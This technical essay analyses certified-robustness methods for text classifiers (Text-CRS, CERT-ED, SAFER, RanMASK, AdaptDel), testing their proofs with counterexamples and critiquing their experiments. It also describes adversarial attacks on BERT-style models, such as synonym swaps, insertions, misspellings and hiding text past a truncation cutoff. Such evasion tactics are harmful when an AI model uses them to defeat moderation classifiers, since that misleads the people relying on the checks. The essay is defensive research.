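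The proof accounts for how many words are missing from a noisy copy, but not which ones. A base classifier's output can depend on which words are missing, and this is enough to make a certificate false. Suppose the text is "film was dull", with n = 3 and p = 0.2, and the base classifier outputs "negative" if "dull" is present and "positive" otherwise. Then pA = 0.8, pB = 0.2 and pA/pB = 4. The noise deletes all three words with probability 0.008, which is below pB, so z_max is 3. C(3, 1) and C(3, 2) are both 3, and C(3, 3) is 1. All of these are below 4, so the radius is 3, and the certificate should cover the deletion of any two words. But if the attacker deletes only "dull", every noisy copy is labelled "positive". The exact condition gives no certificate here, because 0.2 is less than 1 + 0.2 − 0.8 = 0.4.

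There is a second gap in the proof. It assumes that C(z, δ) is at least 1, but this number is 0 when a noisy copy has fewer missing words than the attacker deleted. No noisy copy of the shortened text can have so few, so A loses all the votes it had on such copies. As a result, even a base classifier that only counts the missing words can break the certificate. With two words and p = 0.1, suppose it outputs A only when both words are there. Then pA = 0.81 and pB = 0.19, and the formula gives a radius of 2, which should cover one deletion. After one deletion, A gets no votes at all. (Like the counterexamples for reordering, these two come from checking the proof and are unpublished.)

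For texts of ordinary length, the formula has the opposite fault. In a 43-word news item with p = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, z_max is 43 and pA/pB is 99. C(43, 1) = 43 meets the condition, but C(43, 2) = 903 doesn't. The radius is therefore 1, and the number of deletions has to be below it, so the theorem certifies no deletion where the exact condition certifies five. (In describing their results, Zhang and colleagues count a radius of 2 as covering two deletions. On that reading, the news item would be safe from one.)

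This calculation assumes that the radius is the largest δ for which every value from 0 to δ meets the condition. Taken literally, "the largest δ" would be 43, because there is only one way to choose all 43 words. The certificate would then cover deleting 42 of them, which Zhang and colleagues can't have intended.

The deletion probability also has almost no influence on the formula, because z_max equals n for ordinary texts whatever p is. The table compares the two conditions for a 43-word text at the three noise levels in Text-CRS. The last two columns show the most that 100,000 noisy copies can certify at a 0.1% risk of error:

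| p | Exact, pA = 0.99 | Theorem 5, pA = 0.99 | Exact, all copies agree | Theorem 5, all copies agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 deletions | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 deletions | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 10 deletions | 0 | 24 | 2 |

The exact condition depends only on p and the bounds on pA and pB, so anyone who has kept the vote counts could correct the certificates without retraining a model or drawing new samples.

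### Why deletion noise also covers insertions and substitutions

The argument so far assumes that the attacker only removes words. *RS-Del* (2023) extended deletion noise to attackers who may also insert and substitute. It certified edit distance for classifiers with two labels and applied the method to malware detection, where the sequence is the bytes of a program. *CERT-ED* then adapted the method to text and to any number of labels.

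It may seem odd that deleting words protects against added ones. The reason is that two similar texts become identical once enough words have dropped out of both. Suppose an attacker changes

- "this film was sadly quite dull" to
- "this movie was quite very dull".

This takes three edits: one substitution, one deletion and one insertion. Both texts share the subsequence "this was quite dull". With probability p², the noise deletes both "film" and "sadly" from the original, leaving all or part of that subsequence. It deletes both "movie" and "very" from the altered text with the same probability. The noise acts on the shared words in the same way in both texts, so the two collections of noisy copies overlap by at least p².

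In general, each edit adds at most one word to the list that has to drop out of each text. After r edits, the overlap is at least p^r, and the total variation distance is at most 1 − p^r. By the total variation rule, the answer is safe if pA − pB exceeds 2(1 − p^r), which gives the radius in *CERT-ED*:

r = ⌊log_p((2 + pB − pA)/2)⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. *CERT-ED* reaches this formula through a longer derivation that bounds the vote for each label separately. *RS-Del* had ruled out the usual approach with the Neyman–Pearson lemma because the set of texts within a given edit distance has a complicated shape.

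For p = 0.9, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 6 edits. It can't be larger at this deletion rate, even if pA is 1, because a seventh edit brings the overlap below one half (0.9⁷ is about 0.48). A larger maximum radius requires a higher deletion rate. The maximum is 13 edits at p = 0.95 and 68 at p = 0.99.

*CERT-ED* splits text at spaces, so a misspelled word counts as one substitution no matter how the attacker changed its letters. Moving a word takes two edits, a deletion and an insertion, however far it moves.

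### Which text is the original?

*CERT-ED* also gives radii for attackers who can make only some kinds of edit. These radii are easy to misread, because the certified text is the one the classifier receives, which an attacker may already have changed from an unknown original. If the attacker can only insert words, the original is the certified text with some words removed, and if the attacker can only delete words, the original has extra words that the defender has never seen.

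The conditions differ a great deal, as this table shows for p = 0.9, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01:

| What the attacker did to the original | What the certificate must cover | Condition | Largest r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted up to r words | Removing words from the certified text | p^r > 1 + pB − pA | 37 |
| Deleted up to r words | Adding words to the certified text | p^r > 1/(1 + pA − pB) | 6 |
| Made up to r edits of any kind | Any r edits | p^r > (2 + pB − pA)/2 | 6 |

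The first condition is the exact one derived above. Certifying against added words is harder because an added word appears in a fraction 1 − p of the noisy copies, and the base classifier could label all of those copies differently.

In tests, researchers usually certify a clean text and ask what an attacker could do to it. The first two rows then swap, so a clean text with these values is safe from up to 37 deleted words but only up to 6 inserted words. Applying the "insertion" radius of 37 to words inserted into a clean text would give a false certificate.

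### Results against RanMASK

*CERT-ED* compares its method with RanMASK, which hides words behind a marker and certifies substitutions only. Both use RoBERTa as the base classifier. The test covers AG News, IMDB, a collection of emails for spam detection (Spam-assassin) and two collections for detecting unreliable or satirical news (LUN and SatNews). The table gives ordinary accuracy, followed by the median certified radius in words:

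| Dataset | Average length | Words deleted or masked | Without smoothing | RanMASK | CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.9%, 2 | 93.3%, 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 86.9%, 2 | 88.3%, 2 |
| Spam-assassin | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.7%, 6 | 97.8%, 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 97.9%, 6 | 98.3%, 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 90.1%, 7 | 92.1%, 8 |

On four of the five datasets, *CERT-ED* has the higher accuracy and a radius at least as large. Its radii also give a stronger guarantee, because they cover insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. The exception is AG News, where the texts are short. Masking preserves their length and the positions of the visible words, both of which deletion changes.

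The median radius of 6 for Spam-assassin and LUN is the largest possible at p = 0.9. At least half of these texts would probably get a larger radius if the deletion rate allowed it. The median for IMDB is far below this maximum. *CERT-ED* attributes the drop in accuracy on IMDB to how much sentiment can depend on a single word. For the same reason, a small radius is arguably right for these texts.

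To compare the two kinds of radius, *CERT-ED* also counts the texts each certificate covers, assuming a vocabulary of 50,265 words. On SatNews, its certificates cover up to 10¹⁰ times as many texts as RanMASK's at the same accuracy. This factor is less impressive than it sounds, because one extra edit in a text of this length multiplies the count by several million, and nearly all of the texts counted are nonsense that no attacker would send.

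These certificates use 4,000 noisy copies and have a 5% risk of error, fifty times the risk in Text-CRS. With 4,000 copies, a unanimous vote still certifies the maximum of 6 edits at p = 0.9, so a stricter confidence level would have made little difference in the clearest cases.

*CERT-ED* is also about three times as fast as RanMASK. Certifying a SatNews text took 5.8 seconds, compared with 17.8 for RanMASK. This is presumably because the base classifier processes shorter inputs. Deleting 90% of a 385-word text leaves about 38 words, while masking leaves 385 tokens, most of them mask markers.

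This difference in speed makes the results under actual attacks harder to interpret. With 90% of words deleted or masked, *CERT-ED* did better than RanMASK on all five datasets against three attacks that substitute words or alter characters. On AG News, 56.1% of its answers were still correct under TextFooler, compared with 48.5% for RanMASK. But against Clare, which can also insert words and merge neighbouring ones, it did worse than RanMASK on AG News, with 67.9% correct compared with 77.3%. This is surprising because, of the two methods, only *CERT-ED* has a certificate that covers insertions.

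The likely explanation is the limit of ten minutes per text, since an attack that ran out of time counted as a failure. On AG News, Clare averaged 8,891 queries against *CERT-ED* but only 4,253 against the slower RanMASK. A slow defence can therefore look more robust in this test, and the Clare figures are weak evidence of which method an attacker with more time would find harder to beat.

### Does Text-CRS certify any edits at all?

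*CERT-ED* excludes Text-CRS from this comparison, arguing that Text-CRS certificates allow zero edits in any text longer than two words. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) make the weaker claim that such certificates typically fail to cover edits of any size.

For deletion, the criticism depends entirely on displacement, which doesn't matter under a full shuffle. That leaves only the number of deleted words to account for. Theorem 5 does this badly, but the exact condition does certify deletions. The criticism is therefore wrong about what the noise can certify, although the published formula doesn't provide a valid proof.

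*CERT-ED*'s criticism of the insertion certificate in Text-CRS also depends on the distances between word vectors. To cover r insertions of any words into a text that fills all its slots, the Gaussian radius must be at least √r × D, where D is the largest distance between any two word vectors. According to *CERT-ED*, the radii in Text-CRS are smaller than D, so they don't cover even one such insertion.

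Whether this is true depends on where in the model Zhang and colleagues add the noise, which is unclear from their paper. Two stored BERT vectors of length 1.45 can be at most 2.9 apart, so if the noise is added to these vectors, the largest possible radius of 5.7 would cover three insertions. If the noise is added after BERT's embedding layer has rescaled the vectors, *CERT-ED* is probably right. In a text with enough spare padding, the length of the longest word vector can replace D.

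The deletion noise in Text-CRS can in fact certify all three kinds of edit. The argument about shared words works just as well when dropped words turn into padding and a shuffle follows. One edit still adds at most one word to the list that has to drop out of each text, even if it pushes the last word out of a full text or brings a cut-off word back in. The formula in *CERT-ED* therefore applies unchanged, and the attacker may also rearrange the whole text at no extra cost. (This is again an argument made here, not a published result.)

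The certificates would be small at the noise levels that Zhang and colleagues chose. With p = 0.7, a text is certified against any one edit if pA − pB is above 0.6. With p = 0.3 or 0.5, no text can be certified against even one arbitrary edit. Certifying against six edits would require p = 0.9, as in *CERT-ED*, and the base classifier would have to work with only a tenth of the words and no word order.

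### A deletion rate that depends on length

The right deletion rate varies with the length of the text. The table shows the ceiling on the radius at several rates, and the accuracy and median radius that *CERT-ED* reports for short news items and longer emails:

| Words deleted | Ceiling | AG News (38 words) | Spam-assassin (228 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 94.8%, 0 | 98.2%, 0 |
| 80% | 3 | 93.3%, 2 | 97.8%, 3 |
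| 90% | 6 | 91.7%, 3 | 97.8%, 6 |
| 95% | 13 | 87.8%, 3 | 97.8%, 10 |
| 99% | 68 | 25.1%, 0 | 84.2%, 25 |

At a 99% deletion rate, the noise deletes every word of a 38-word item in about two thirds of the copies, and accuracy is the same as guessing among four topics. An email of average length still has two or three words left, which is often enough to recognise spam. A single rate for a collection of short and long texts is therefore too high for the short ones or too low for the long ones.

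*AdaptDel* makes the rate a function of length. To see what this can gain, suppose the defender always wants to keep about ten words. The rate is then 90% for a text of 100 words and 97.5% for one of 400. The ceiling rises roughly in proportion to length, from 6 edits to about 27. (The ten-word rule is only an illustration. Huang and colleagues allow any function of length.)

An insertion or deletion now also changes the deletion rate. If an attacker adds a word to a 100-word text, the defender deletes each of the 101 words with a slightly higher probability. Even when the added word is deleted, each shared word had a different chance of deletion in the two texts, so the simple formula for the radius doesn't apply.

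Huang and colleagues solve this by sorting the noisy copies by the number of words they keep. When the deletion rate rises, copies with few words become more likely and copies with many words less likely, by a factor that depends only on how many words are left. In the worst case, A's votes come from the copies with the most words, because their probability falls most. Huang and colleagues add up the original probabilities of these copies, longest first, until the total reaches the smallest share of the vote that A can have on the noisy copies common to both texts. They then calculate what that share becomes under the new rate. This gives a valid lower bound on A's vote, although not always the best possible one.

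The bound depends only on A's original vote, the lengths of the two texts and the length of their longest common subsequence. The defender can therefore check each combination of insertion, deletion and substitution counts instead of every possible edited text. For a radius of 6, there are only 28 ways to divide six edits among the three kinds.

A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and tunes the deletion rate on data. Across four datasets, Huang and colleagues report stronger certificates at the same certified accuracy, with little or no loss of ordinary accuracy. In the best case, the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by 30 orders of magnitude. In *CERT-ED*'s results, each extra edit adds six or seven orders of magnitude, so this is roughly five more edits per text.

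All these methods still need thousands of noisy copies for each certificate. LipsLev, a method presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, certifies edit distance in a single run of the classifier, without smoothing. It limits how much one edit can change the classifier's scores, so the top label's lead determines how many edits the text can withstand. But this limit has to be built into the network, which LipsLev does for convolutional networks. Deletion smoothing can instead use any pre-trained model as it is, though further training on texts with missing words improves accuracy.

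## What did the Text-CRS experiments measure?

Zhang and colleagues report high certified accuracy both for unaltered test texts and for texts that an attack has already changed. With one exception, however, the figures don't measure how many texts are safe from an edit of a given size.

### The set-up

The experiments use news items from AG News (four topics) and reviews from Amazon and IMDB (positive or negative). The Amazon reviews average 81 words. The base classifiers are a one-layer bidirectional LSTM with 150 units, which takes GloVe vectors as input, and the standard 12-layer BERT. Zhang and colleagues kept the embeddings fixed and trained the rest of each model on noisy texts. They trained a separate copy of each model for every combination of dataset, operation and noise level, which gives 72 smoothed classifiers.

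The Text-CRS experiments tested each classifier on 500 texts. They used Cohen's sampling routine with 100,000 noisy copies per text and 99.9% confidence, so each result took about 50 million runs of the base classifier. With 500 texts, a result near 90% has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points.

### Certified accuracy on unaltered texts

These are the results for BERT on IMDB, where the ordinary model without smoothing had an accuracy of 91.5%:

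| Operation | Noise setting (low, medium, high) | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 50, 100, 250 synonyms | 89.6% | 83.6% | 78.8% |
| Reordering | groups of n/4, n/2, n words | 92.2% | 92.4% | 91.8% |
| Insertion | σ = 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 | 90.8% | 88.4% | 84.0% |
| Deletion | p = 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 91.4% | 90.2% | 89.2% |

The LSTM lost more accuracy under strong noise. Its certified accuracy for insertion on IMDB fell to 71.4%, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 86.2%. Zhang and colleagues also average certified accuracy across all operations, datasets and models. With the best noise level for each combination, the average is 90.2%, one point below the average ordinary accuracy. At the high noise level, it is 86.5%.

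The paper gives no radius for these figures. In the certification procedure as printed, a text gets a certificate whenever the lower bound on pA exceeds one half, however small the resulting radius. The figures therefore seem to be certified accuracies at radius 0, meaning the share of texts that the smoothed classifier labels correctly without abstaining, even if the certificate doesn't cover a single edit.

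The low noise level usually gave the best results, which is unsurprising given this measure. A model with no noise would do very well, because every copy of a text would be identical to the original. The vote would be unanimous, and almost every correctly classified text would count as certified, with a radius of 0.

To cover even the smallest edit, A needs a larger share of the vote. The table gives the required pA for an IMDB text, assuming that pB is 1 − pA:

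| Smallest edit | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping a word for its closest synonym | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Swapping two neighbouring words | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Inserting one common word (BERT) | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Deleting one word | 0.85 | 0.65 |

(The first two rows use the Text-CRS formulas, except that a full shuffle needs only a majority. The insertion row assumes a word vector of length 0.95 and noise on BERT's stored vectors. The deletion row uses the exact condition instead of Theorem 5.)

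Reordering at the high noise level is the exception, because a full shuffle covers every reordering once A has a majority. Certified accuracies in this setting range from 83.4% for the LSTM on IMDB to 94.4% for BERT on AG News, the strongest results in the experiments.

### Against SAFER and CISS on substitution

SAFER and CISS certify only substitution, so Zhang and colleagues compare them with Text-CRS on that operation. Their results include two exceptions to their claim that Text-CRS is more accurate in every setting. SAFER is 0.2 points more accurate for the LSTM on Amazon at low noise, and CISS is 5.2 points more accurate for BERT on IMDB at high noise (84.0% against 78.8%).

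Text-CRS beats SAFER in 17 of 18 settings, by an average of 2.8 points. Many of the individual differences are within the margin of error, but such a consistent lead is unlikely to be due to chance. It probably arises because the Text-CRS noise picks close synonyms more often than distant ones.

It's less clear that Text-CRS gives the better guarantee. In SAFER's experiments, certified accuracy rose as the synonym lists grew from 20 to 100 words, but in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, SAFER always does best with the shortest lists. This suggests that SAFER's figures there, too, require only a majority of the vote. If so, the comparison shows which smoothed classifier labels more texts correctly, but not which withstands more substitutions.

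### How accuracy falls as the radius grows

Zhang and colleagues also plot certified accuracy against radius. The curves fall as the radius grows and then drop abruptly to zero. As with images, stronger noise makes the curve start lower but extend to larger radii.

For insertion, the radius formula shows how quickly the requirements rise. A text counts at a given radius only if the lower bound on pA is at least:

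| Radius | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.748 |
| 2 | out of reach | 0.977 | 0.909 |
| 4 | out of reach | out of reach | 0.996 |

A radius is "out of reach" if even 100,000 identical answers would not be enough to certify it. Certified accuracy is zero at a radius of 2, so the 90.8% for BERT on IMDB at σ = 0.5 can't apply there.

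The deletion plots are consistent with the main figures being for radius 0. In four of the six plots, the labels on the vertical axis stop at 60%, although the main figures for the same models are between 85% and 94%. The plots may leave out texts whose radius is exactly 0. For an IMDB review of average length, Theorem 5 gives a radius of 0 unless pA is at least about 0.995. Even a unanimous vote gives such a review a radius of only 1, which covers no deletions because the theorem's inequality is strict.

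Zhang and colleagues also tested insertion with 20,000, 100,000 and 200,000 noisy copies. More copies raised the certified accuracy curves and extended them to larger radii. The gain at radius 0 must be small, because the share of the vote needed for a certificate only falls from about 51.1% to 50.3%. The largest possible radius grows from 3.39σ to 3.98σ.

The number of noisy copies sampled mattered more on IMDB than on AG News. This may be because more IMDB texts have a pA close to what a given radius requires. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger number of possible noisy copies of a long text. That seems less likely, because the precision of an estimated vote share depends on the share and the sample size, not on how many different copies are possible.

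### The test with five attacks

The second set of experiments uses texts altered by automatic attacks. For each dataset and model, Zhang and colleagues ran each attack against the ordinary model until they had 1,000 texts that fooled it. Each altered text had to stay close in meaning to the original, as measured by a separate sentence-encoding model. They then gave 500 of these texts to the smoothed classifier, with 20,000 noisy copies per text.

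TextFooler swaps synonyms and WordReorder shuffles a few consecutive words. SynonymInsert adds synonyms of words already in the text, while BAE-Insert adds words suggested by a language model. InputReduction removes the least important words one by one. These are the averages over the datasets and models:

| Attack | Text-CRS, noise matched to the attack | Text-CRS, insertion noise only | SAFER | CISS |
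|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 88.0% | 78.1% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| WordReorder | 86.9% | 86.2% | 80.0% | 65.5% |
| SynonymInsert | 79.3% | 79.3% | 71.8% | 58.0% |
| BAE-Insert | 77.1% | 77.1% | 75.7% | 59.1% |
| InputReduction | 77.1% | 69.9% | 66.8% | 54.3% |
| Average | 81.7% | 78.1% | 76.2% | 58.9% |

The Text-CRS columns show what Zhang and colleagues call certified accuracy. The SAFER and CISS figures show this only for TextFooler. In the other rows, they show the share of texts classified correctly.

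The ordinary models score 0% on these texts because the test includes only texts that fooled them, so the score is a poor measure of how often the attacks work. TextFooler fooled the LSTM on about 98% of the AG News items it was tried on, but WordReorder did so on only 24%.

The attacks also did not target the smoothed classifiers. An attacker who knows about the defence would search for edits that change the smoothed vote, as the attacks in the *CERT-ED* experiments did. These figures measure how well Text-CRS handles edits designed for a different model, which is an easier test.

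The original label may no longer fit some of the altered texts, so some predictions counted as correct may be wrong for the text as altered. Zhang and colleagues used a 2023 version of ChatGPT to check whether each altered text had a similar meaning to the original. It answered yes for 73% of the texts on average, but for only 53% with WordReorder on Amazon reviews. These yes-or-no answers are weak evidence about meaning.

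### Were the altered texts inside the radius?

A certificate for the original text would rule out the attack if the attacker's edit fell within the certified radius. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether it did. They start from the altered text and count it as certified if the correct label has a clear majority among randomised copies of that text. With 20,000 copies, a share of about 51.1% is enough, so the result is very close to the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy on altered texts.

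For example, suppose a review has a deletion radius of two words, and an attack removes eight. The smoothed classifier may still label the shortened review correctly, and the test would then count it as certified. But the original certificate did not cover this attack, and a different set of eight deletions might have succeeded.

When SynonymInsert was used against the LSTM, most edits probably fell outside the radius. Zhang and colleagues used the noise level with the best certified accuracy, which for insertion was always the lowest, σ = 0.1. At that level, with 20,000 copies, no text can have a radius above 0.34. If there is enough padding, one inserted word is inside that radius only if its vector is shorter than 0.34, which means the vector's 300 numbers must have a typical size below 0.02. Yet 70% to 84% of the altered texts counted as certified.

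A certificate for the altered text can still be useful if its radius includes the original, because both texts then get the same label. This doesn't work for InputReduction, because the original contains words that the altered text lacks, and the deletion certificate in Text-CRS covers only removing words.

When the noise is a full shuffle, the WordReorder certificate covers every reordering. The full shuffle was the best noise level for the LSTM on Amazon, so its 91.2% result is a genuine certified accuracy on those texts.

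### Where the 64-point lead comes from

Zhang and colleagues report an average certified accuracy of 81.7%, which they describe as a 64% improvement over the state of the art. The 64% is the difference in percentage points from SAFER's average of 17.3%. SAFER scores 86.5% on one attack, and they count it as 0% on the four it can't certify, so its average is 86.5% divided by five.

On average, SAFER correctly classified between 67% and 80% of the texts from those four attacks. Zhang and colleagues also report that these results reduce Text-CRS's lead to 5.5 points. They add that accuracy without certification is usually higher than certified accuracy, which would put Text-CRS at a disadvantage in this comparison. That is true in general, but the certified figure here requires little more than a correct majority vote, so the two methods are measured in nearly the same way.

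Even this smaller lead depends on knowing the attack in advance. Text-CRS used a different smoothed classifier for each operation to reach 81.7%, whereas SAFER used its substitution noise throughout. With insertion noise against all five attacks, Text-CRS averages 78.1%, about two points more than SAFER. It does better on the four attacks outside SAFER's scope but eight points worse on TextFooler.

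Text-CRS leads CISS by 22.8 points when CISS's correct answers count. Most of this lead comes from IMDB, where CISS averaged only 29% on the altered texts, worse than guessing between two labels. Its certified accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews was above 82%, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain the drop. On the other two datasets, Text-CRS with BERT is ahead by about eight points.

### Which results depend on the disputed theorems?

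The gaps in Theorems 1, 2 and 5 don't affect the main accuracy figures or the results under attack. Those figures depend only on the votes, because a text counts towards them if the correct label has a clear majority.

The radius plots depend on the theorems, so the gaps in the theorems affect the curves for substitution, deletion, and reordering with the two smaller group sizes. The reordering curves for the full shuffle understate the guarantee. The insertion curves are sound as distances between vectors, but it is unclear how many words they cover for BERT.

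All the Text-CRS figures here come from its authors' own experiments. *CERT-ED* doesn't provide an independent check because it left Text-CRS out of its experiments. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) builds on RanMASK's random masking instead. Its radius is the number of changed words in a text that has first been shortened to its most informative words. This radius can't be compared directly with rank steps, displacement or distances between vectors.

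## What must be true for a certificate to hold in use?

Even a correctly proved certificate protects a deployed classifier only under certain conditions. For example, every text inside the radius must deserve the same label, and the attacker must make the kind of edit the certificate covers. A proof about the classifier cannot establish these two conditions, because they depend on the language and the attacker.

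### Neighbouring texts with different labels

Deleting one word turns "this film was not good" into "this film was good". If a certificate for the first sentence covers one deletion, the smoothed classifier gives both sentences the same label, so it must be wrong about one of them. More generally, if a certified radius includes a text with a different correct label, the classifier makes an error within that radius, and it is robust there only because it ignores a word that affects the correct label.

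Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe an extreme case, a classifier that returns one particular label with probability 0.75 for every input. With two labels, its radius at every input is 0.67σ under Gaussian noise and two edits under 90% deletion noise. On a collection with equally many positive and negative reviews, its certified accuracy at these radii would be 50%, even though it ignores the text.

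Certified accuracy may not reveal a classifier that ignores only negation. A test set rarely contains both a review and a version of it that differs only by a "not", so the classifier can label the review correctly without being tested on the other version. A defender would have to write the missing versions and test the classifier on them separately.

### Are the substitutes in attacks really synonyms?

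Substitution methods are supposed to avoid this problem by allowing only synonyms. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), whether the changes made by two substitution attacks preserved a text's meaning. They proposed 4 as the minimum for a valid attack. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack averaged 2.70. In one review, for example, TextFooler changed "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

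Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's limits until its average rating was about 4. Across five datasets, its success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Much of the attack's success seems to have depended on swaps that changed the meaning, although some of the drop may come from valid swaps that the stricter limits also excluded.

In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) used WordNet, a database that lists the synonyms for each sense of a word, to check 26,600 swaps that PWWS made in news items. PWWS is an attack that also takes its synonyms from WordNet. Only 20.2% of the new words were synonyms for the sense used in the text. Another 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense of the original word, like "urge" for "recommend" in "I highly recommend it".

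Their second test is more relevant to certificates, because SAFER and Text-CRS build their lists from words with similar vectors. Chiang and Lee took the 30 nearest neighbours of each attacked word, using vectors adjusted to bring synonyms closer together. On average, only 1.2 of the 30 were WordNet synonyms of the word in any sense. WordNet is a strict standard, and software rather than people identified the senses, so the number of acceptable substitutes may be higher. Even so, a list of 100 or 250 neighbours probably contains many words that aren't synonyms.

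However, a certificate only requires the label to stay the same, not the meaning. A news item about football can survive many bad synonyms and still be about sport. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested the label directly. They showed 378 people original and altered reviews of up to 50 words and asked whether each was positive or negative. All the altered reviews had fooled a model. The table shows how often people chose the original label, for four of the nine attacks and overall:

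| Reviews | Original label |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% |
| Altered by TextFooler | 85.9% |
| Altered by PWWS | 74.8% |
| Altered by BAE | 55.4% |
| Altered by Clare | 55.4% |
| Altered, all nine attacks | 71.9% |

BAE and Clare use a language model to suggest new words, and people's answers on the texts they altered were little better than guesses. People's answers on TextFooler's texts were much better than its rating for meaning would suggest. In the paper that introduced TextFooler, *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), people's labels for original and altered film reviews also agreed 92% of the time, although that check used only 100 examples. But crowd workers in *BERT is Robust!* (2021) tended to disagree that the new words preserved the meaning, whichever attack had chosen them.

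These reviews have only two possible labels, so when an attack changed both the model's answer and the reader's, the model was right about the altered text. If a certificate had ruled out the change in the model's answer, the model would have been wrong.

A small radius doesn't solve the problem either, because changing one well-chosen word can be enough to change the label people choose. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the number of altered words and whether people still chose the original label.

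It is difficult to check automatically whether an altered text has kept its meaning. Zhang and colleagues used ChatGPT to do this, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that language models used as judges did only slightly better than chance on 6,442 human-labelled samples. That study tested whether the models could tell if attacks on AI safety rules had succeeded, not whether synonyms preserved meaning, so its result is only a reason for caution.

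### Edits that the certificate doesn't measure

Attackers can choose edits that look small to a reader but are large in the certificate's measure, or have no size in it at all. Here are some ways to alter "this film was not good":

| Altered text | Characters edited | Words edited |
|---|---|---|
| this film was not go0d | 1 | 1 |
| this film was notgood | 1 | 2 |
| this film was not g o o d | 3 | 4 |
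| nobody could call this film good | many | 5 |

A synonym certificate covers none of these four edits. RanMASK covers only "go0d", because the other three change the number of words. *CERT-ED* can cover all four in principle, but its median radius on IMDB reviews was only two words.

Zhang and colleagues leave misspellings aside because a spell checker can correct them. But if the defender relies on a spell checker, the certificate applies to the corrected text, so the defender needs to know how many corrected words a single typing error can change. A checker that uses context might also correct the neighbouring words differently.

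The certificates do not cover paraphrases because it is hard to rewrite a whole sentence and preserve its meaning. This reason is weaker now that language models can paraphrase fluently. A paraphrase may replace most of the words in a sentence, so it can easily exceed any certified radius in this field.

Even when a certificate covers the right kind of edit, its protection depends on how the size of the edit is measured. Cullen and colleagues prove that a certificate in one measure can fail to rule out attacks that are small in another. Suppose an attacker replaces every word in a 215-word review with a neighbour whose vector is 0.83 away. Each word moves only a short distance, but the total L2 size is √215 × 0.83, or about 12.2. That is more than 5.7, the largest possible radius for insertion noise in Text-CRS.

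Cutting texts to a fixed length also lets an attacker hide content from the classifier. If the classifier reads only the first 256 tokens, an attacker can put an insult after 256 harmless ones. The certificate is still valid, because nothing after the cut-off can affect the answer, but the answer is useless to a moderator. The defender could classify the text in blocks of 256 tokens instead, but then one insertion near the beginning would change every later block.

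### Several operations at once

Zhang and colleagues allow the attacker to combine substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion. But they train a separate classifier for each operation, with its own noise, and the certificates for single operations don't together guarantee robustness to a combination of them.

Suppose a classifier labels a review "negative" if it contains "dull" or "tedious", and "positive" otherwise. The original review is "this film was dull and tedious":

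| Edit | Text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Swap "dull" for "slow" | this film was slow and tedious | negative |
| Delete "tedious" | this film was dull and | negative |
| Both | this film was slow and | positive |

This classifier withstands any one swap or any one deletion, but not both together. The defender can't apply the two certificates in sequence, because the deletion certificate covers only deletions from the original review. After the swap, the attacker deletes a word from a different text, which may have a smaller certified radius or none.

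To cover mixed edits, the defender needs a single classifier smoothed with noise that handles all of them, such as Gaussian noise with a full shuffle or the random deletion in *CERT-ED*. Separate classifiers don't help, because the substitution classifier has no guarantee against deletions, the deletion classifier has none against swaps, and a text with both kinds of edit is outside both certificates.

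### The defender's list and the attacker's list

An attacker doesn't have to keep to SAFER's synonym list, and most attacks come with their own limits on how different a new word may be. The table compares the minimum cosine similarity between the old and new word:

| Source of the limit | Minimum similarity |
|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.5 |
| GeneticAttack | 0.75 |
| SAFER's certificate | 0.8 |
| TextFooler as tightened by Morris and colleagues | 0.9 |

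The figures suggest that SAFER's list is too narrow, because TextFooler can make a swap with a similarity of 0.6, which the certificate doesn't cover. The list also seems too wide, since it includes swaps with a similarity of 0.82 that readers may find change the meaning. The figures are only roughly comparable, because the word vectors may differ and the tightened attack also had a limit on the similarity of whole sentences.

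Lowering SAFER's limit to 0.5 would cover more attacks, but it would also connect far more words into large groups, where the noise lists overlap less and the certificates are weaker.

The defender also has to use exactly the noise described in the proof. For SAFER, adding words to the synonym list can change how much the noise lists overlap, so a defender who updates the list has to recompute the certificates. The Text-CRS substitution theorem holds only if the lists keep the same shape after a swap, and the Text-CRS insertion certificate holds only if the word vectors don't depend on context.

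### A small risk for each text

The small risk of error in each smoothing certificate adds up over many texts. At the settings used in the experiments, the average number of false certificates can be as high as:

| Method | Risk per text | In 1,000 texts | In a million texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-CRS | 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 |
| SAFER | 1% | 10 | 10,000 |
| *CERT-ED* | 5% | 50 | 50,000 |

Among the 500 texts behind each Text-CRS result, the chance of at least one false certificate could be up to 39%. Successful attacks would probably be much less common, because a false certificate means that the radius may be too large, and an attacker still has to find an edit that exploits this.

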